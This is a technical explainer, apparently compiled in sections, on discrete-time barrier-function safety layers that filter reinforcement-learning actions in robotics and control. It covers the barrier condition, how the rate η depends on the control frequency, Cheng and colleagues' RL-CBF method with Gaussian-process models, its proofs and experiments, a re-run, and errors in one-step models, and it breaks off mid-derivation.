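# Discrete-time barrier-function safety layers in reinforcement learning training

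## What is a discrete-time barrier safety layer, and where does it act during training?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to control a system by trial and error. It observes the system's state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its rule for picking actions (its policy) to collect more reward over time. When the system is a robot arm or a cooling plant, some of the actions the agent tries can break it. A discrete-time barrier safety layer is a component between the agent and the system that is meant to prevent this. At every decision, the layer uses a model to predict the next state under the action the policy picked (the proposed action) and checks how much of the remaining safety margin would be lost. If too much would be lost, the layer substitutes the nearest action that passes the check. The system receives only the resulting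 action, called the executed action.

The danger comes from exploration. An agent cannot find better actions without trying some whose results it does not know, so its policy usually contains deliberate randomness, and early in training its actions are close to arbitrary. If the reward includes a penalty for unsafe states, the agent still has to incur that penalty before it can learn from it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that the agent must break the constraints often enough for the bad outcomes to spread through its estimates of future reward. They tested such penalties on four simulated tasks, with six widths for the penalized zone near the boundary. Under every width, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation.

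In simulation, a violation only requires a reset. According to *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019), a real system would probably fail or break before the agent learned a good controller. A policy that is safe only after training cannot prevent this. Damage can also be gradual. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a walking robot that wore holes in its feet over time while learning on hardware. A safety layer protects only against harms written into its safety condition, and gradual wear is easy to leave out.

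### Three clocks

A simulated training run has three clocks, and a good deal of confusion about safety claims comes from mixing them up.

The shortest time step is the physics step, with which the simulator integrates the equations of motion. The control step Δt is the time between two decisions of the agent. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), for example, all the robots make decisions at 50 Hz, but the physics step is 0.005 s for three of them and 0.002 s for the fourth, so the simulator takes four or ten physics steps per decision. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) runs its simulator at 500 Hz for numerical stability, while the agent decides at 100 Hz and each action is repeated for five physics steps. Real hardware moves continuously, so it has no physics step.

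Keeping the action constant from one decision to the next is called a zero-order hold. A system that evolves continuously while its input changes only at discrete instants is a sampled-data system, and any robot under digital control is one. A fairly long hold has benefits. In the muscle-robot experiments, the lower decision rate made learning more efficient and more robust. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), which studies how motor controller settings affect learned policies, failures from jitter on transfer out of simulation fell from 21.8% at 100 Hz to 5.0% at 10 Hz. People therefore often choose Δt to help learning, but with a longer hold the safety layer must predict further ahead and wait longer before its next correction.

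Learning updates, in which the algorithm changes the policy's parameters, happen least often. Cheng and colleagues index control steps by t and rounds of policy learning by k. Their safety layer, a barrier controller, acts at every t, while the policy and the learned part of the dynamics model change only at each k. Within one control step, the agent reads the state and samples a proposed action, the layer turns it into an executed action, and the actuators hold that action for Δt. The algorithm uses the resulting data at the next learning update. The layer acts from the first action onward, before the policy has learned anything.

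The word "step" is therefore ambiguous. An hour of simulated experience at 50 Hz with a physics step of 0.005 s contains 720,000 physics steps and 180,000 decisions. If the policy changes after every ten-second episode, it also contains 360 learning updates. *Lambda-Hold Control* (2026), a study of simulated muscle-driven movement, plots learning speed against both simulation steps and decision steps because the two are not interchangeable. The distinction also matters for safety claims, because the layer can fail once per decision and the meaning of a failure probability "per step" depends on which step it refers to.

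### Safe set, barrier function and forward invariance

In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the constraint set, where the designer requires the system to stay, from a safe set inside it. From any state in the safe set, some sequence of allowed actions keeps the system in that set indefinitely. Their running example is a car on a race track. A car just inside the edge and heading for it at full speed is still in the constraint set, but it is outside the safe set because no steering or braking can keep it on the track. At higher speeds, the safe set lies further from the edges of the track.

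A barrier function h assigns each state a number that serves as its safety margin and is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. Some papers flip the sign; *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025), for example, defines safe states as those where h ≤ 0. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. The safety layer is meant to make the safe set forward invariant, whatever actions the policy proposes.

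Control theorists first developed barrier functions for continuous time, where the condition limits how fast h may fall at each instant. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended them to discrete time and applied the result to a two-legged robot finding its way among moving obstacles. Written for a state x_k at decision k, the discrete-time barrier condition is

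h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_k), with η between 0 and 1.

The barrier rate η is the largest fraction of the margin that the system may lose in one control step. The margin may never shrink if η = 0, while η = 1 allows the system to lose all of it in one step, provided the next state is still safe. Many papers use γ or α for the same quantity, including *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026). A more general version allows the permitted loss to be any suitable increasing function of h. *Koopman-Based Linear MPC for Safe Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls the proportional case a discrete-time exponential barrier function because of the bound that follows from it.

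That bound is h(x_k) ≥ (1 − η)^k h(x_0), and the proof is a short induction. Suppose h(x_0) ≥ 0 and every executed action satisfies the condition. For k = 0 the two sides are equal. If the bound holds at step k, then

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_k) ≥ (1 − η)(1 − η)^k h(x_0) = (1 − η)^{k+1} h(x_0).

The second inequality holds because multiplying by 1 − η, which is not negative, preserves the order. The right-hand side never drops below zero, so the state is in the safe set at every decision.

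This argument holds for any policy, including a half-trained network or one that picks actions at random. It depends on two premises. The first is that x_{k+1} is the state the system actually reaches, although the layer can only check a predicted state. The second is that some allowed action satisfies the condition at every state in the safe set. The usual definition of a discrete-time control barrier function includes this second premise, so a function such as distance to the wall does not automatically qualify. Mulagaleti and Del Prete describe constructing valid barriers as an open problem. They also prove that if the condition can be satisfied throughout a larger region around the safe set, suitable actions bring a system that starts in that region but outside the safe set back towards it.

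### The layer as an optimization problem

With F for the one-step model and A for the set of actions the actuators can deliver, the layer solves

a_exec = argmin over a in A of ‖a − a_prop‖², subject to h(F(x, a)) ≥ (1 − η) h(x).

The layer makes the smallest change needed, so it leaves an action that already passes unchanged. Other safety filters switch controllers instead of adjusting the action. *SLowRL* (2026), a method for fine-tuning walking robots on hardware, hands control to a separate recovery policy whenever its filter predicts a violation. Wang and colleagues observe that switching at the boundary restricts the controller least in principle, but can cause chatter when the task controller keeps driving the system towards that boundary. They favour minimal-change filters for smoothness.

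The layer's optimization problem is harder to solve in discrete time than in continuous time. In continuous time, the action enters the rate of change of h linearly for most robot models, which gives a quadratic program that standard solvers handle quickly. In discrete time, the action passes through F and then through h, which may be nonlinear. Agrawal and Sreenath therefore obtained a general nonlinear program, which reduces under certain conditions to a quadratic program with quadratic constraints. Cheng and colleagues recovered an ordinary quadratic program by using only affine barriers, whose safe sets have flat sides, and a model that is affine in the action. Their version also includes a slack ε, the amount by which the layer may violate the condition when no allowed action satisfies it.

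F is often a rough physical model plus a correction learned from data. The correction estimates the residual, which is the difference between the observed next state and the physical model's prediction. A common way to learn it is with a Gaussian process, a regression method that uses measurements to give a mean estimate and an uncertainty for any new state. The uncertainty is typically larger far from the data, and the RL-CBF algorithm of Cheng and colleagues uses it to make the check stricter.

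The choice of F can also affect the barrier's relative degree, which is the number of derivatives, or of time steps, before the action has any effect on h. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives position and altitude limits as the typical problem in robotics, since motors often affect acceleration and not position directly. If a model computes the next position from only the current position and velocity, the action has no influence on the result, so the layer cannot use it to satisfy a barrier that depends only on position. Including the acceleration held over the time step adds a term ½aΔt² that the action can change, though at 50 Hz the coefficient of a is only 0.0002 s². *Zero-order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) states more generally that a constraint of high relative degree stays that way if the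 discrete model is badly chosen. It also notes that the discrete-time condition gives no theoretical guarantee for the motion between two samples.

### η is a rate per step

The effect of η depends on the control rate. With η = 0.1, the condition guarantees that at least 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 of the margin remains after one second at 10 Hz, but only 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005 at 50 Hz. Raising the control rate without changing η therefore loosens the condition considerably.

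For example, suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall. Let h be its distance d from the wall and let the action be its speed v, held for Δt. The next distance is d − vΔt, so the barrier condition becomes v ≤ ηd/Δt, a speed limit proportional to distance. With η = 0.1 and the cart one metre from the wall, the limit is 1 m/s at a control rate of 10 Hz and 5 m/s at 50 Hz.

To keep the decay per second fixed, start from the continuous-time condition that h may fall no faster than αh, where α is a rate per second. Over an interval Δt this guarantees at least the fraction exp(−αΔt) of the initial margin. Setting 1 − η equal to that fraction gives

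η = 1 − exp(−αΔt).

Wang and colleagues derive a more general link, in which the permitted decay rate need not be proportional to h. Here, η = 0.1 at 10 Hz corresponds to α ≈ 1.05 per second. The cart compares as follows.

| Control rate | Share of margin guaranteed after 1 s, η kept at 0.1 | Speed limit at 1 m, η kept at 0.1 | Converted η | Speed limit at 1 m, converted η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
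| 10 Hz | 0.35 | 1 m/s | 0.100 | 1.00 m/s |
| 50 Hz | 0.005 | 5 m/s | 0.021 | 1.04 m/s |
| 100 Hz | 0.00003 | 10 m/s | 0.010 | 1.05 m/s |

With the converted values the guaranteed share after one second is 0.35 in every row.

In theory, η = 0.1 is still safe at 50 Hz, because the induction works for any η in the allowed range. The shares in the table are worst-case bounds, so a cautious policy may never come near them. But the cart may not be able to brake hard enough. At 10 Hz, a cart that follows the limit slows from 1 m/s to 0.9 m/s in 0.1 s, a deceleration of 1 m/s². With the same η at 50 Hz, it must slow from 5 m/s to 4.5 m/s in 0.02 s, a deceleration of 25 m/s², or about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity. If the brakes cannot deliver that, the proof no longer applies, because it assumes that an allowed action always exists.

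Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, tested how η (their γ) changes behaviour by simulating a point mass that steers around a circular obstacle under acceleration control. Unlike a safety layer, their controller plans several steps ahead, and its control step is 0.2 s. With a five-step plan, the closest approach to the obstacle was 1.48 m at η = 0.1 and 0.11 m at η = 0.5. At η = 1 the path was almost the same as that of a controller with a constraint that only forbids contact, which did not turn until it was near the obstacle and then grazed it. A one-step version, the closest in the study to a safety layer, still turned late at η = 0.4. A smaller η starts the avoidance earlier, but Zeng and colleagues note that if it is too small, there may be no action that satisfies the condition. They knew of no automatic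 way to choose η.

### The one-step linear safety layer

The safety layer that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018 has the same place in the loop and the same minimal-change objective, but a weaker condition. It keeps a measured quantity c, such as a temperature, below a threshold C at the next step. A small neural network g, trained beforehand, takes the state s and returns the sensitivity of c to each component of the action, so that the predicted next value is c(s) + g(s)·a. If at most one constraint is active at a time, the correction needs no solver:

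a_exec = a_prop − λ g(s), with λ = max(0, [g(s)·a_prop + c(s) − C] / [g(s)·g(s)]).

Writing h = C − c turns the constraint into h(next state) ≥ 0, which is the barrier condition with η = 1. This condition doesn't limit how quickly the system may approach the threshold, so for the cart one metre from the wall at 10 Hz, the layer would permit 10 m/s. That speed is safe only if the cart can stop instantly at the next decision, and a cart with momentum would hit the wall.

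Dalal and colleagues accounted for inertia by having the layer start correcting before the agent reaches the limit. In their two Ball tasks, the agent sets a ball's velocity every fourth time step. The ball must stay between 0 and 1 along each axis, and the layer starts correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. In the two Spaceship tasks, the agent controls thrust, so momentum matters more. There the gap is 0.05 in a corridor whose walls are 1.11 apart. With these gaps, agents trained with deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard algorithm, never violated the constraints in any of the four tasks over ten random seeds, and they learned faster than agents without the layer.

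The result is good but narrower than "no violations during learning" suggests. The count covers only the evaluation episode run after each training episode, and in the Ball tasks it refers to the outer box, not the tightened one. For each task, the network g was trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions, collected before the safety layer existed. Each of these episodes ended when time ran out or a constraint broke. On a real plant, Dalal and colleagues expect a conservative backup controller to take over when a constraint breaks. The gaps are fixed distances that suit a particular top speed and control step, so a heavier ship or a slower controller would need new ones.

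## How does the original method with a Gaussian-process model work?

Cheng and colleagues presented RL-CBF as the first algorithm to combine barrier functions with model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from rewards without a model of the system. Only the safety layer uses one, a physical model corrected by a Gaussian process (GP).

### The model and its correction

The layer predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the executed action a:

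s′ = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s).

The designer supplies f and g, which together form the nominal model. The function f gives the next state when the action is zero, and g(s)a is the effect of the action. The term d is the nominal model's error. Cheng and colleagues expect this error to be large in practice, for example when a robot model ignores friction and flexing. They treat the system as deterministic.

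Each transition provides one measurement of d, namely the residual s_{t+1} − f(s_t) − g(s_t)a_t. To generalize from these residuals to new states, the GP needs a kernel k(s, s′), a function that takes large values for similar states and small values for dissimilar ones. With n measured residuals y, the estimate at a new state s* is

μ(s*) = k*ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(s*) = k(s*, s*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k*.

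Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured states, k* contains those between s* and each measured state, and σ_n² is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean μ is a weighted sum of the measured residuals. The variance σ² equals k(s*, s*) when there are no data, and measurements at similar states reduce it. The layer assumes that d(s*) lies within k_δ σ(s*) of the mean, which holds with probability 1 − δ under the GP model. Setting k_δ = 2 gives a probability of about 95%.

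The state usually has several components, such as position and speed, and the GP treats each one independently. *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (Cheng, 2021), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, lists this as a limitation because errors in different components may be related.

Inverting the matrix is the slowest step. The time it takes grows with the cube of n, so a GP that kept every measurement would soon become too slow. A run of 200 episodes with 200 steps each produces 40,000 measurements, and inverting the matrix for all of them takes 64,000 times as much computation as inverting one for 1,000. Cheng and colleagues therefore refit the GP after each episode, using only the latest batch of about 1,000 points. They mention sparse and local GPs as alternatives, and note that any model with usable uncertainty bounds would work.

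Discarding old data makes the variance rise back towards its no-data value in regions that recent episodes did not visit, so the layer becomes more cautious there again. This errs on the safe side as long as the no-data variance is large enough to cover the nominal model's errors. The same condition matters in the first episode, when the algorithm has no measurements and the layer relies on the nominal model and the variance the kernel assigns. Cheng and colleagues do not specify the kernel they used.

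### From the barrier condition to a quadratic program

RL-CBF uses affine barriers, h(s) = p·s + q, where p is a vector and q a number. Inserting the model gives

h(s′) = p·f(s) + p·g(s)a + p·d(s) + q,

which is linear in the action. The only unknown term is p·d(s). Each component of d can differ from its estimated mean by at most k_δ times its standard deviation, and in the worst case every error reduces h. The term is therefore at least p·μ(s) − k_δ|p|·σ(s), where |p| contains the absolute values of the components of p.

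Let a_corr be the correction that the layer adds to the proposed action. At every decision the layer solves

minimize ‖a_corr‖² + K_ε ε over a_corr and ε ≥ 0, subject to

p·[f(s) + g(s)(a_prop + a_corr) + μ(s)] − k_δ|p|·σ(s) + q ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε,

a_low ≤ a_prop + a_corr ≤ a_high.

The last line keeps the executed action within the actuator limits. The weight K_ε on the slack is very large, for example 10¹², so the layer uses slack only when the constraints can't be met without it. Several barriers can go into the same program as additional constraints.

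The program in the 2019 paper omits the condition ε ≥ 0, which Cheng includes in the thesis. Without this condition, a solver could lower the objective by making ε negative and the predicted margin as large as possible, almost however large a correction this required, because the weight on ε is huge. The layer would then push the action towards its limit at every step instead of making the smallest change. The reported pendulum behaviour, described below, fits the version with ε ≥ 0.

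The safe set must have flat sides for the optimization to remain a quadratic program. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, object that this restricts the method to obstacles with flat faces in collision avoidance. They instead use a continuous-time condition, which stays linear in the action even for curved barriers.

The inverted pendulum from the first experiment shows how the parts of the program interact. Its state is the angle θ from upright and the angular speed ω, and its action is a torque u between −15 and 15. With time step δt, gravitational acceleration G, mass m and length l, the next angle is

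θ′ = θ + ω δt + (3G/2l) sin θ δt² + (3/ml²) u δt².

The real pendulum has m = l = 1, while the nominal model uses 1.4 for both. For illustration, take δt = 0.05 s, G = 10, η = 0.2 and the barrier h = 1 − θ, which is zero when the pendulum leans 1 radian to one side. At θ = 0.8, h is 0.2, so it must be at least 0.16 after the next step.

Suppose the pendulum is moving outwards at 1 rad/s and the policy proposes zero torque. The nominal model predicts an angle of 0.869, leaving a margin of 0.131. In this model each unit of opposing torque adds about 0.0027 to the margin, so a torque of −10.7 would be just enough. If the GP has a mean of zero and an uncertainty margin k_δσ of 0.01 for the angle, the layer has to apply a torque of about −14.3 instead. At an outward speed of 1.5 rad/s, even the full torque of −15 secures a margin of only 0.137, and the slack must cover the missing 0.023.

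### Lemma 1 and the enlarged safe set

Let C be the set of states where h ≥ 0. Lemma 1 states that if the program has a solution with ε = 0 at every state in C, the layer makes C forward invariant with probability 1 − δ.

The proof takes two steps. When d(s) lies inside the GP's range, the left-hand side of the barrier constraint is no larger than the true h(s′). The constraint then implies h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s), which is the discrete-time barrier condition for the real system, and the usual induction keeps the state in C. (The GP's range applies to one state at a time, so extending the probability to a whole run takes more argument than the proof contains.)

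The second part of the lemma deals with slack. Let ε_max be the largest slack the program needs anywhere in C, and let C_ε be the enlarged set where h ≥ −ε_max/η. If the slack is also at most ε_max everywhere in C_ε, the layer makes C_ε forward invariant with probability 1 − δ.

To prove this, start from what the constraint now ensures:

h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε_max.

Add ε_max/η to both sides. Because ε_max/η − ε_max = (1 − η)ε_max/η, the result is

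h(s′) + ε_max/η ≥ (1 − η)[h(s) + ε_max/η].

The function h + ε_max/η therefore satisfies the barrier condition without slack. C_ε is the set where this function is nonnegative, so the first part of the argument applies to C_ε.

Slack lets h fall by up to ε_max more per step than the barrier condition allows. Once h is negative, though, the condition requires the system to recover a fraction η of the shortfall at every step. These two effects balance when the shortfall reaches ε_max/η, because the required recovery then equals ε_max. In the pendulum example, a maximum slack of 0.023 would move the boundary from 1 radian to about 1.12 with η = 0.2, and to about 1.46 with η = 0.05.

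The requirement on C_ε is demanding. At the outer edge, where h = −ε_max/η, the constraint with full slack reduces to h(s′) ≥ h(s), so some allowed action must be able to keep h from falling further. The lemma therefore doesn't prove that a system too weak to stay in C will stop a little way outside it, unless the actuators can regain control before the system reaches the outer edge.

Cheng and colleagues assume that the designer supplies a valid safe set, one that some controller can make forward invariant. They note that finding such a set is difficult and takes a lot of computation. Without a valid set, the system may reach states from which it can't remain safe. The layer then keeps the state as close to the safe set as it can, which they call graceful degradation. They leave learning the safe set to future work.

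Their pendulum task shows why this assumption matters. They define the safe region by angle alone, so a pendulum at 1 radian counts as safe even when it is swinging outwards at 8 rad/s. With the example's step of 0.05 s, that pendulum travels 0.4 radians before the next decision, and full torque can reduce that by only 0.11 radians. The program needs slack at such a state, so the first part of Lemma 1 does not cover the task with a barrier on angle alone. A run can still avoid violations if the pendulum starts slowly and the layer keeps it from reaching such speeds.

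### Compensating for the policy and guiding it

In the simplest arrangement, the layer adds a correction to the policy's proposed action without passing that correction to the learning algorithm. Cheng and colleagues call this compensating control. It is as safe as the program allows, but they consider it a poor way to learn because the algorithm updates the policy based on actions that the system never received.

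For example, suppose the policy proposes a torque of 5 near the edge of the safe region and the layer adds −12, so the pendulum receives −7. The reward reflects −7, but the next update searches for improvements around 5. Cheng describes the problem in terms of the policy gradient, the estimate of how the reward changes with the policy's parameters. The gradient formula assumes that the policy alone generated the data, but the policy and the layer generated them together.

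With guiding control, the corrections from earlier rounds become part of the proposal. Write u_k(s) for the output of the policy in learning round k and b_j(s) for the correction that the layer made in round j. The proposed action in round k is

a_prop = u_k(s) + b_0(s) + b_1(s) + … + b_{k−1}(s),

and the layer adds a new correction b_k(s) if this sum fails the check. In the example, an unchanged policy would now lead to a proposal of 5 − 12 = −7, which passes, and exploration would continue around −7. Over time the new corrections should shrink towards zero.

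Computing this sum exactly is impractical. Every earlier correction depends on the policy of its own round, so the algorithm would have to store all the earlier policy networks and solve one quadratic program after another at every decision. Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with a single neural network B_k(s). One round then works as follows:

1. At each decision, the algorithm samples u_k(s), adds B_k(s), solves the quadratic program for b_k(s), and applies u_k(s) + B_k(s) + b_k(s).
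2. It stores the transition for the GP, and the state together with the total correction B_k(s) + b_k(s) for the network.
3. After the episode, it refits the GP, updates the policy, and trains B_{k+1} on the stored corrections.

Each new network learns the previous network's output plus the latest correction, so the corrections accumulate without the algorithm having to keep a growing list of old policies. The first round has no correction network, so only the safety layer corrects the policy's actions. At the end of training, the algorithm returns the policy, the correction network and the safety layer as one controller.

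### Which guarantees survive the approximation

Theorem 2 has a safety part and a performance part. The safety part extends Lemma 1 to guiding control, and replacing the exact sum with a network does not affect it, because the quadratic program runs after the network and constrains the total action. If B_k is wrong, the proposed action is worse and needs more correction, but the executed action still satisfies the same constraint.

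The performance part applies when the agent learns with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy may move in one update. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π, γ the discount factor, and π_k^prop the policy in round k before the layer's final correction. Then

J(π_k^prop) ≥ J(π_{k−1}) − 2λγδ_π/(1 − γ)².

Here π_{k−1} is the policy that the system followed in the previous round, including corrections, and δ_π is the size of the trust region. The constant λ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage, which is how much better or worse its actions are on average than those of π_{k−1}.

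The proof starts from an existing inequality for TRPO, under which the change in reward is at least the new policy's average advantage minus a penalty for the distance between the old and new policies. The average advantage can't be negative, because TRPO could always have kept the old policy, whose average advantage is zero. The distance in the penalty is between π_{k−1} and π_k^prop, which both add the same sum of corrections to a policy network's output. Shifting two probability distributions by the same amount doesn't change the distance between them, so the combined policies are only as far apart as the two networks' distributions, which TRPO keeps close.

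When the network B_k replaces the exact sum, the two shifts are no longer identical, and this step fails. Cheng and colleagues say the performance bound then may not hold. According to Emam and colleagues, an inaccurate correction network could even harm the agent's learning.

Losing the bound matters little, though. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the permitted drop in reward is 19,800 times λδ_π, so the bound is useful only if the trust region is extremely small. The proof also treats δ_π as a limit on total variation distance, whereas TRPO limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which controls total variation only through a square root. Finally, the bound applies to the action before the last correction, not the action the system receives. Cheng and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, because the last correction quickly decays to zero in their experiments.

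### The two simulated experiments

Cheng and colleagues added their layer to TRPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and compared each combination with the same algorithm without the layer.

| | Inverted pendulum | Car following |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Torque, from −15 to 15 | Acceleration of the fourth of five cars, from −100 to 100 |
| Hard safety limit | Angle within 1 radian of upright | At least 2 m to the neighbouring cars |
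| Error in the nominal model | Mass and length 1.4 instead of 1 | Drag coefficient 0 instead of 0.1, and wrong driver gains |
| Violations with the layer | None | None |
| Violations without it | Severe during learning | Collisions in almost all trials |

The paper, its appendices and the account of the experiments in Cheng's thesis all omit details needed to judge these results: the time step δt, the barrier rate η, the number of trials and the formula for the car barrier. Without the number of trials, a count of zero violations can't be turned into a bound on the violation rate.

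In the pendulum task, TRPO and DDPG both came close to the best achievable reward very quickly when combined with the layer. Without it, they sometimes found equally good controllers, but more slowly and less reliably. In a representative run, the pendulum moved to the edge of the safe region under the first policy and stayed there, because the policy was poor and the layer corrected its actions only as much as safety required. Under the last policy, the pendulum quickly settled upright and the layer made no corrections.

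The layer had more than enough torque to counter gravity at 1 radian. With G = 10, full torque accelerates the real pendulum by 45 rad/s², while gravity pulls it outwards with 12.6 rad/s² at that angle. The errors in mass and length also make the real pendulum respond 2.7 times as strongly to torque as the nominal model predicts. This error depends on the action, so d(s), which depends only on the state, can't represent it.

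What Cheng and colleagues call the pendulum's true dynamics is a pair of discrete update equations: the one for the angle given above, and

ω′ = ω + (3G/2l) sin θ δt + (3/ml²) u δt.

The simulated pendulum therefore has no motion between decisions, so the experiment can't show whether a pendulum would leave the safe set between them. The equations also make keeping the pendulum safe easier, because they compute the new angle from the new speed. The torque thus affects the angle within a single step, and a barrier that depends only on the angle can work. Under constant acceleration, a real pendulum's angle would respond half as much during that step.

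The car task is more complicated because the layer must also predict other drivers. Each car's acceleration is its command minus 0.1 times its speed, and the nominal model leaves out this drag term. At the drivers' desired speed of 30 m/s, the drag is 3 m/s². The second and third cars brake when the gap in front of them falls to 6 m. The fifth car reacts to the third car rather than to the controlled car directly in front of it, so the controlled car often has to accelerate to avoid being hit from behind. The layer's model of the other drivers uses gains of 3.5 for speed and 18 for braking, while the true values are 4 and 20.

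The reward encourages low fuel use and adds a penalty of 500 divided by the gap whenever a neighbour is within 3 m. The agent may cross this soft limit, but the barrier imposes a hard limit of 2 m.

With the layer, neither TRPO nor DDPG broke the 2 m limit. Without it, both caused collisions in almost all trials, even late in training. TRPO with the layer learned faster than TRPO alone and reached a higher reward, although TRPO alone matched it in some runs. DDPG never found a good policy, with or without the layer. This supports the main claim, since the layer prevented violations even when learning failed.

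The reward of DDPG with the layer was high at first and then fell. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a few lucky early trials, in which the rear driver slowed down and the controlled car could cruise without accelerating. In most trials, cruising forces the car to accelerate hard at the last moment.

Two features of the car task make the result a less convincing test of the theory. An acceleration of 100 m/s² is about ten times that of gravity and far beyond any road car, so the layer almost always has an action strong enough to keep the gap. Cheng and colleagues also added random noise to every car's acceleration, although the theory assumes a deterministic system. The margin k_δσ covers uncertainty about d and shrinks as data accumulate, but the noise does not shrink. The layer kept a clean record in these trials despite the noise, but that success does not follow from Lemma 1.

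The missing barrier formula also matters here because a barrier on the gap alone may have too high a relative degree for a one-step check. Emam and colleagues had this problem in their variant of the task and used a barrier that also includes the gap's rate of change. Their barrier is based on squared distance, so it can't be the affine barrier from 2019.

### An independent re-run of the pendulum task

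A small independent test did not reproduce the faster learning. For *A Brief Look into How Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods Compare to "Unsafe" Methods*, Hamilton (2020) modified the published DDPG code for the pendulum and ran it with three random seeds, one of them from the original work. The task differed from the one in the 2019 paper, with a safe range of 15 degrees on either side of upright and a torque range that Hamilton gives as −2 to 2. The step was 0.05 s, the standard value for this simulated pendulum, but it is unclear whether Cheng and colleagues used it too.

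Hamilton noticed that the code starts every training episode from a safe state when DDPG has the layer, but from a random angle anywhere on the circle when it doesn't. When plain DDPG also started near upright, it learned about as fast as the version with the layer. The starting states, rather than the layer's guidance, may therefore account for much of the reported advantage. Random starts could also inflate the violation count of the algorithms without the layer. If the 2019 baselines started at random angles, about 68% of their episodes began more than 1 radian from upright, which is outside the safe region.

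Hamilton then tested each final controller 100 times, from starting states near upright. Plain DDPG stayed within the safe range in every run for all three seeds. The controller with the correction network and the safety layer did so for two seeds, but left the safe range in all 100 runs for the third. This result would have been very unlikely if the premises of Lemma 1 had held, so either a premise failed in the modified task or the code did not implement the method correctly. Hamilton's results don't show which. These tests took place after training, so they do not contradict the 2019 report of no violations during learning, but they show that running a controller with the safety layer is not enough to make it safe.

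## What happens when the one-step model or the barrier is wrong?

The safety proof for RL-CBF assumes that the one-step model's errors stay within known bounds and that the actuators can enforce the barrier from every state in the safe set. The layer checks only its own predictions, so it may not detect when either assumption fails. For example, a wrong model can predict a safe next state just before the system leaves the safe set.

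### Four sources of the one-step model

Consider a mass at position p with velocity v. The agent's action is a force that gives the mass an acceleration a for one control step Δt.

Euler discretization multiplies the current rates of change by Δt:

p′ = p + vΔt, v′ = v + aΔt.

In a one-step model of a moving mass, the action can affect the next velocity but not the next position. If the mass is moving at speed v towards a wall at distance d, and the barrier is h = d, the barrier condition over a time step Δt becomes d − vΔt ≥ (1 − η)d. The action does not appear in this condition, so either every action satisfies it or none does. When none does, slack has to cover the whole shortfall. Changing the action would not reduce that slack, so the smallest correction is zero and the layer lets the proposed action through unchanged.

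Exact discretization solves the equations of motion over the whole step:

p′ = p + vΔt + ½aΔt².

The barrier limits the action to a ≤ 2(ηd − vΔt)/Δt². Dividing by Δt² makes this limit very sensitive to errors. At 50 Hz, an error of 1 mm in the predicted position changes the limit by 5 m/s².

For an agent that trains in a simulator, the simulator's update rule is the true dynamics. Many physics engines, and the pendulum equations of Cheng and colleagues, compute the new velocity first and use it to compute the new position. With one physics step per control step, the action's coefficient in the next position is then Δt², twice the exact value. With n physics steps, it is Δt²(n + 1)/(2n), which approaches the exact value as n grows. A layer that uses the one-step coefficient on a real machine will overestimate how far a correction moves the mass by a factor of two, and so brake half as hard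 as it should.

The designer can also fit a model to recorded transitions, which in principle recovers whichever coefficient produced the data. But its effect is so small that measurement noise can easily hide it.

| Source of the model | Coefficient of a in the next position | Value at 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Euler discretization | 0 | 0 |
| Exact discretization | ½Δt² | 0.0002 s² |
| Simulator, velocity first, one physics step | Δt² | 0.0004 s² |
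| Simulator, velocity first, ten physics steps | 0.55Δt² | 0.00022 s² |
| Fit to data | estimated | depends on the data |

*Zero-order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* gives a general rule for Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the dynamics at several points within a step. The action appears in the predicted barrier value only if the method's order is at least the constraint's relative degree. Position has relative degree two for the mass, so the action does not appear when a position barrier is predicted with Euler's method, which has order one.

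The relative degree can also differ from one region of the state space to another. In *Enhanced safe control for arbitrary relative degree*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a generalized discrete-time barrier function that covers constant and varying relative degrees by looking ahead over a chosen horizon. They prove that the original continuous-time system stays within a bounded distance of the safe set if the sampling period is below a threshold. This guarantee is weaker than forward invariance because the system may leave the safe set by up to that distance.

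### Why an accurate model can break the quadratic program

Most robot models are control-affine in continuous time, meaning the action enters the rate of change linearly. Exact discretization usually destroys this property, because the action changes the state during the step and the changed state then enters the nonlinear parts of the dynamics.

For example, take a car with constant speed v and heading θ whose action is the turning rate ω. Its sideways position y changes at the rate v sin θ, and θ changes at the rate ω, so the model is control-affine. After one step, however,

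y′ = y + (v/ω)[cos θ − cos(θ + ωΔt)].

A limit on y′ is therefore a nonlinear constraint on ω, but the constraints in a quadratic program must be linear. Euler's method would give y′ = y + v sin θ Δt, which is simple but does not include the action ω.

*Zero-order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* describes a compromise. It linearizes the dynamics around the current state and solves the linear equations exactly. For the car this gives

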